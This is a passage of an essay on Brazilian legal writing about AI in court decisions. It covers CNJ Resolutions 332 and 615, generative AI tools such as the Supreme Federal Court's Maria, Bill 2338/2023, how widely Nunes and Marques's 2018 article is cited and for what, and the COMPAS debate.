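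The survey describes each system's team, data and monitoring, but it cannot settle whether the tools discriminate, because that would require comparing error rates between groups of litigants. The evaluation is also not independent, because Tauk and Salomão help run the centre that made the survey, and Salomão sits on a court whose tools the survey covered.

An outside audit can find faults that a general description of a system could easily miss. In 2017 the Supreme Federal Court used software to assign cases from Lava Jato, a large corruption investigation, and people complained that nobody could see how the software worked. The Court let researchers from the University of Brasília examine it in 2019. Sales and colleagues report that the researchers found weaknesses that made the draw easier to manipulate. The audit concerned the random assignment of cases, not bias against litigants.

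Some systems are too complex to follow even when their code is open. For these, Tauk and Salomão see promise in explainable AI, a set of techniques for explaining how a model works in terms its users can understand.

Nunes and Aurélio Viana wrote in January 2018, before Nunes's article with Marques, that it was "very dangerous" to transfer strictly decision-making functions to machines. They objected partly because the systems were not transparent. In 2023, Nunes and Otávio Morato de Andrade published an article on explainable AI as a possible way to make algorithmic models more legitimate and reliable. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis moved from the danger of opaque systems to ways of making them understandable.

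### The CNJ's rules and generative AI

In August 2020, the CNJ issued Resolution 332 on ethics, transparency and governance in court AI. Tauk and Salomão say it was inspired by the 2018 European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems. The resolution required that judges be able to review a proposed decision and the data behind it, and that courts permit outside audits. Article 23 discouraged the use of AI in criminal matters, especially to suggest predictive decisions.

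Under article 7, a court that could not remove a discriminatory bias from a model had to stop using the model. The rule is strict but hard to apply without first deciding which error rates should be equal.

Resolution 615 replaced these rules in March 2025. It also covers generative AI, which produces new text or other content on request. Under Article 19, judges may use these tools to support their decisions, but may not let the tools decide autonomously, without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. The judge remains fully responsible for the result.

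Luengo and Santos quote this article in favour of their ban, but it allows machines to support the decision as long as the judge reviews the output. Luengo and Santos would exclude such support when the judge is forming a conviction. They also point to four provisions on bias, and to the parties' right to be informed about the systems and to contest them.

Another paragraph of article 19 makes that right harder to use. When a judge drafts a ruling with the help of generative AI, the court's internal system must record it, but the judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling. A party who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to contest its use. Because disclosure is optional, the resolution falls short of the first condition set by Roque and Santos.

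Generative AI comes closer to the reasoning of a case than the classifiers in use in 2018. In December 2024, the Supreme Federal Court introduced Maria, a system that helps draft case reports and summaries of the justices' opinions. Individual use is harder to track. Lopes cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of judicial operators, a group not limited to Brazil, said they used tools such as ChatGPT for work.

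These tools can invent precedents. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited rulings that one of them had made up. The tools also raise the problem of secrecy again. A court can inspect a classifier that its own staff built, but a judge who uses a commercial language model usually has no access to its training data or internal workings.

Congress has considered broader legislation, including Senate Bill 5051/2019, which would have limited AI decision systems to assisting human decision-makers. In December 2024, the Senate approved a more comprehensive proposal, Bill 2338/2023, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version classifies systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law where individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law are at risk, but it excludes systems that assist with administrative work. A program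 that sorts appeals could therefore escape the stricter rules if a court describes sorting as administrative, even where the label the program assigns largely determines the outcome.

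## How widely the article is cited, and for what

At least five later works cite Nunes and Marques's article. The true number is probably higher, since these took little searching to find. Three web searches in December 2026 turned up no citation count for the article in any index.

Even an official count would be hard to interpret. Scopus and Web of Science mainly cover selected journals, while Brazilian jurists publish much of their work in books, edited collections and theses. Google Scholar covers more of these, but it misses many citations in printed books because it counts only those in texts its software can read.

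*O juiz-robô e o crepúsculo da atividade decisória humana* (Viana, 2021), an article on robot judges, lists 49 references, of which 42 are books or book chapters and only three are journal articles. If the works that cite Nunes and Marques are divided similarly, a journal index would include only a small share of them.

An index built from reference lists would probably also miss a text that is quoted but not listed. Viana, for example, quotes page 684 of a 2021 text by the jurist Rômulo Valentini but leaves it out of the reference list. A reader can still trace the quotation because the page number matches Valentini's chapter in the 2021 edition of a collection that Nunes co-edited.

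Melo Ribeiro (2025), in *Inteligência artificial no Direito*, used CONPEDI's database, Index Law Journals, to study Brazilian publications on AI and law. The database suits Brazilian law better than an international index, but because it covers journals, it leaves out most books.

### A small check of reference lists

Of three journal articles on AI and judicial decisions, only *Inteligência artificial e julgamento por computadores*, by Cardoso, Pessoa and Melo (2022), cites the 2018 article. Viana's article and the 2022 article by Ávila and Corazza do not cite it.

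We can infer almost nothing about Brazilian legal scholarship as a whole from this ratio, because all three articles came from searches for the subject and are not a representative sample. Even in a random sample, one in three would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1% and 91%.

Four other works also cite the article, but they don't belong in the ratio, because a search for an article naturally turns up works that quote it. Together with Cardoso and colleagues, they show what other writers use it for:

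| Work | Year | What it takes from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Roque and Santos | 2021 | Definition of an algorithm |
| Flores and Santos | 2021 | Definition of algorithmic bias and account of its causes |
| Sales and colleagues | 2021 | Blind spots and biased data |
| Cardoso and colleagues | 2022 | Definition of bias, COMPAS, the case against machine decisions |
| Neves | 2024 | COMPAS, opacity, the case against machine decisions |

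Neves's work is a dissertation, while Roque and Santos, like Cardoso and colleagues, wrote journal articles.

The two articles that don't cite Nunes and Marques both cite other works by Nunes. Ávila and Corazza use a 2018 book on judges' cognitive biases that Nunes wrote with Natanael Lud and Flávio Pedron. They also reach the same conclusion as Nunes and Marques in similar terms, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent support. Viana, who had written a book on precedent with Nunes, quotes a 2021 column by him. Counting only citations of the article would therefore understate how far Nunes's ideas have spread.

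The latest citation found is Neves's, from 2024. The check found none from 2025 or 2026, but it was too small to show that jurists have stopped using the article. They still write about its subject. In *Acesso efetivo à justiça e discriminação algorítmica* (2025), published in a journal of the Santa Catarina state court, Sousa and Furtado ask how court AI affects access to justice when its designers ignore the way different forms of disadvantage combine.

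The check covered only academic works and left out court decisions, CNJ documents and foreign journals, so it is unclear whether those cite the article.

### What other writers take from it

Cardoso and colleagues cite the article seven times for several purposes, though an index would normally record these as a single citation. Two citations support the background facts that almost half of British law firms already used AI to produce and review documents, and that Brazil's federal attorneys had a program, Sapiens, that suggested legal arguments. One concerns machine learning, one defines algorithmic bias, two concern COMPAS, and the last supports the conclusion that machines should not judge.

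Cardoso and colleagues take their definition of algorithmic bias from the article, citing page 425. Flores and Santos cite page 426 for the same definition.

The definition is part of a criticism of the CNJ. In its 2020 resolution on court AI, the CNJ told courts to look for prejudices that had influenced a tool's development. Cardoso and colleagues object that this assumes neutral data are attainable, when all the data come from an unequal society. They cite Nunes and Marques on how the machine learns from those data. Flávia Pessoa, one of the three, is a labour judge and former member of the CNJ, so Nunes and Marques's article has at least reached someone who helped run the institution.

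Some of the ideas that others cite Nunes and Marques for came from earlier work. Roque and Santos quote their explanation of an algorithm, with its calculator and pen-and-paper test, but Ávila and Corazza credit it to Valentini's 2017 doctoral thesis. The point about blind spots comes from Cathy O'Neil, whom Cardoso and colleagues quote directly in English. They also directly cite the Oxford research by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman for the claim that machine learning repeats existing discrimination. On these points, the article mainly introduces other people's work in Portuguese. Its own contribution is to connect these ideas with the rights of parties in Brazilian procedure.

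Cardoso and colleagues cite the article for the COMPAS questions about convicted relatives, school performance and drug users, which they see as clearly discriminatory. They also cite it for the statement that a higher score means a longer sentence, which is too simple because the ruling in *Loomis* did not let the score determine the sentence. They write that the racial gap came to light during that case, but ProPublica revealed it in a separate analysis.

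Isabela Ferrari, Daniel Becker and Erik Navarro Wolkart also helped bring the COMPAS example into Brazilian legal writing. They discussed it in another law journal in September 2018, two months before Nunes and Marques, and Cardoso and colleagues cite both articles.

Reichelt (2021) later discussed COMPAS in *Inteligência artificial e direitos fundamentais processuais no âmbito cível*, published in the same journal as Nunes and Marques's article, but reached a different conclusion. Reichelt argues that the program's errors did not breach the right to an impartial judge, because it had no preference for a particular party and no stake in the case. In Reichelt's view, the fault was that it relied on facts the law should treat as irrelevant. Reichelt also reports David Sumpter's explanation of why black defendants in Broward County reoffended more often, which is that they were usually younger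 when the police arrested them, and young people reoffend more. This explanation concerns the difference in reoffending rates that makes it impossible to equalise every measure of error, but does not address the complaint about secrecy.

Neves cites the article for the claim that an algorithm whose method is hidden violates the *contraditório* and the right to a full defence. Cardoso and colleagues make a similar complaint but rely on the American jurist Frank Pasquale, who argues that digital systems are opaque because the companies and officials who benefit made them that way. Pasquale's explanation fits a trade secret such as Northpointe's better than it fits a neural network that its own programmers can't follow.

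In their conclusion, Cardoso and colleagues cite page 440 of the article when they write that giving AI a judge's function would widen the inequalities of the Brazilian court system and support them with "technological decisionism". Brazilian jurists use "decisionism" to criticize judges who decide by their own will instead of by law. The phrase suggests that a machine could make an arbitrary decision look like a technical result.

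Cardoso and colleagues develop the thesis further, rejecting machine decisions even in the case most favourable to automation, a repetitive appeal to which a binding precedent applies. Someone still has to check whether the case differs from the precedent and whether the precedent should stand, because otherwise a mistake in the precedent could be repeated indefinitely. They also see a problem with opaque tools that only assist the judge, because the parties can't examine those tools in order to challenge them.

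None of the five citing works sets out to refute Nunes and Marques. Roque and Santos, who are more open to machine decisions, come closest to disagreeing. A larger search may find fuller criticism.

### The edited collection

The argument also circulated through *Inteligência artificial e direito processual*, a collection that Nunes edited with colleagues. Nunes and Marques have a chapter in it, "Decisão judicial e inteligência artificial: é possível a automação da fundamentação?" ("Judicial decisions and artificial intelligence: is it possible to automate the giving of reasons?"). The chapter appears in the part on automated decisions and algorithmic bias in both the second edition (2021, chapter 27) and the third (2022, chapter 29).

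Neither edition lists the 2018 article, so the chapter is not simply a reprint under the old title. It is 46 pages long in both editions, compared with the article's 27, though it may reuse some of the earlier text. Its title shifts the emphasis from bias to the duty to give reasons.

The preceding chapter is by Valentini, who takes a much more favourable view of automation. Viana reports that Valentini's 2017 thesis claimed existing technology could draft a valid judgment without human intervention, with reasoning that met article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Valentini gave two main reasons for trusting such drafts. The first was that specialists can audit an algorithm, but nobody can inspect a judge's mind. The second was that judges already sign drafts written by their assistants, so the judge's approval makes a judgment legitimate, whoever wrote the text.

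Valentini also proposed a legal version of the Turing test, which a program passes if a legal professional reading its judgment would think a human judge wrote it. Viana objects that this standard is too low, because human judgments are often poor and a convincing text may not reveal how much weight the program gave to the parties' arguments. This objection is sound, and it applies equally to an assistant's draft that the judge signs without reading. Viana still ends by predicting that algorithms will be the judges of the future.

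The collection presented these opposing views to the same readers, some of them judges. Two justices of the Superior Court of Justice, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, wrote or co-wrote chapters, and the court's digital library holds the contents pages of both editions. The court therefore had access to the book, but this does not show that any judge relied on Nunes and Marques in a decision.

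Nunes later edited another collection, *Direito processual e tecnologia* (Nunes, Werneck and Lucon, 2024), on how technology is changing procedural law around the world.

Nunes also returns to COMPAS in the 2021 column that Viana quotes, asking whether human supervision of AI decisions reduces the risks. Nunes points out that COMPAS always ran under human supervision, as an aid to judges, and adds that even trained people find it hard to balance their own view against an algorithm's. Some trust the machine too much, while others reject its advice too readily. These points address the weakness in the 2018 article's distinction between deciding and advising.
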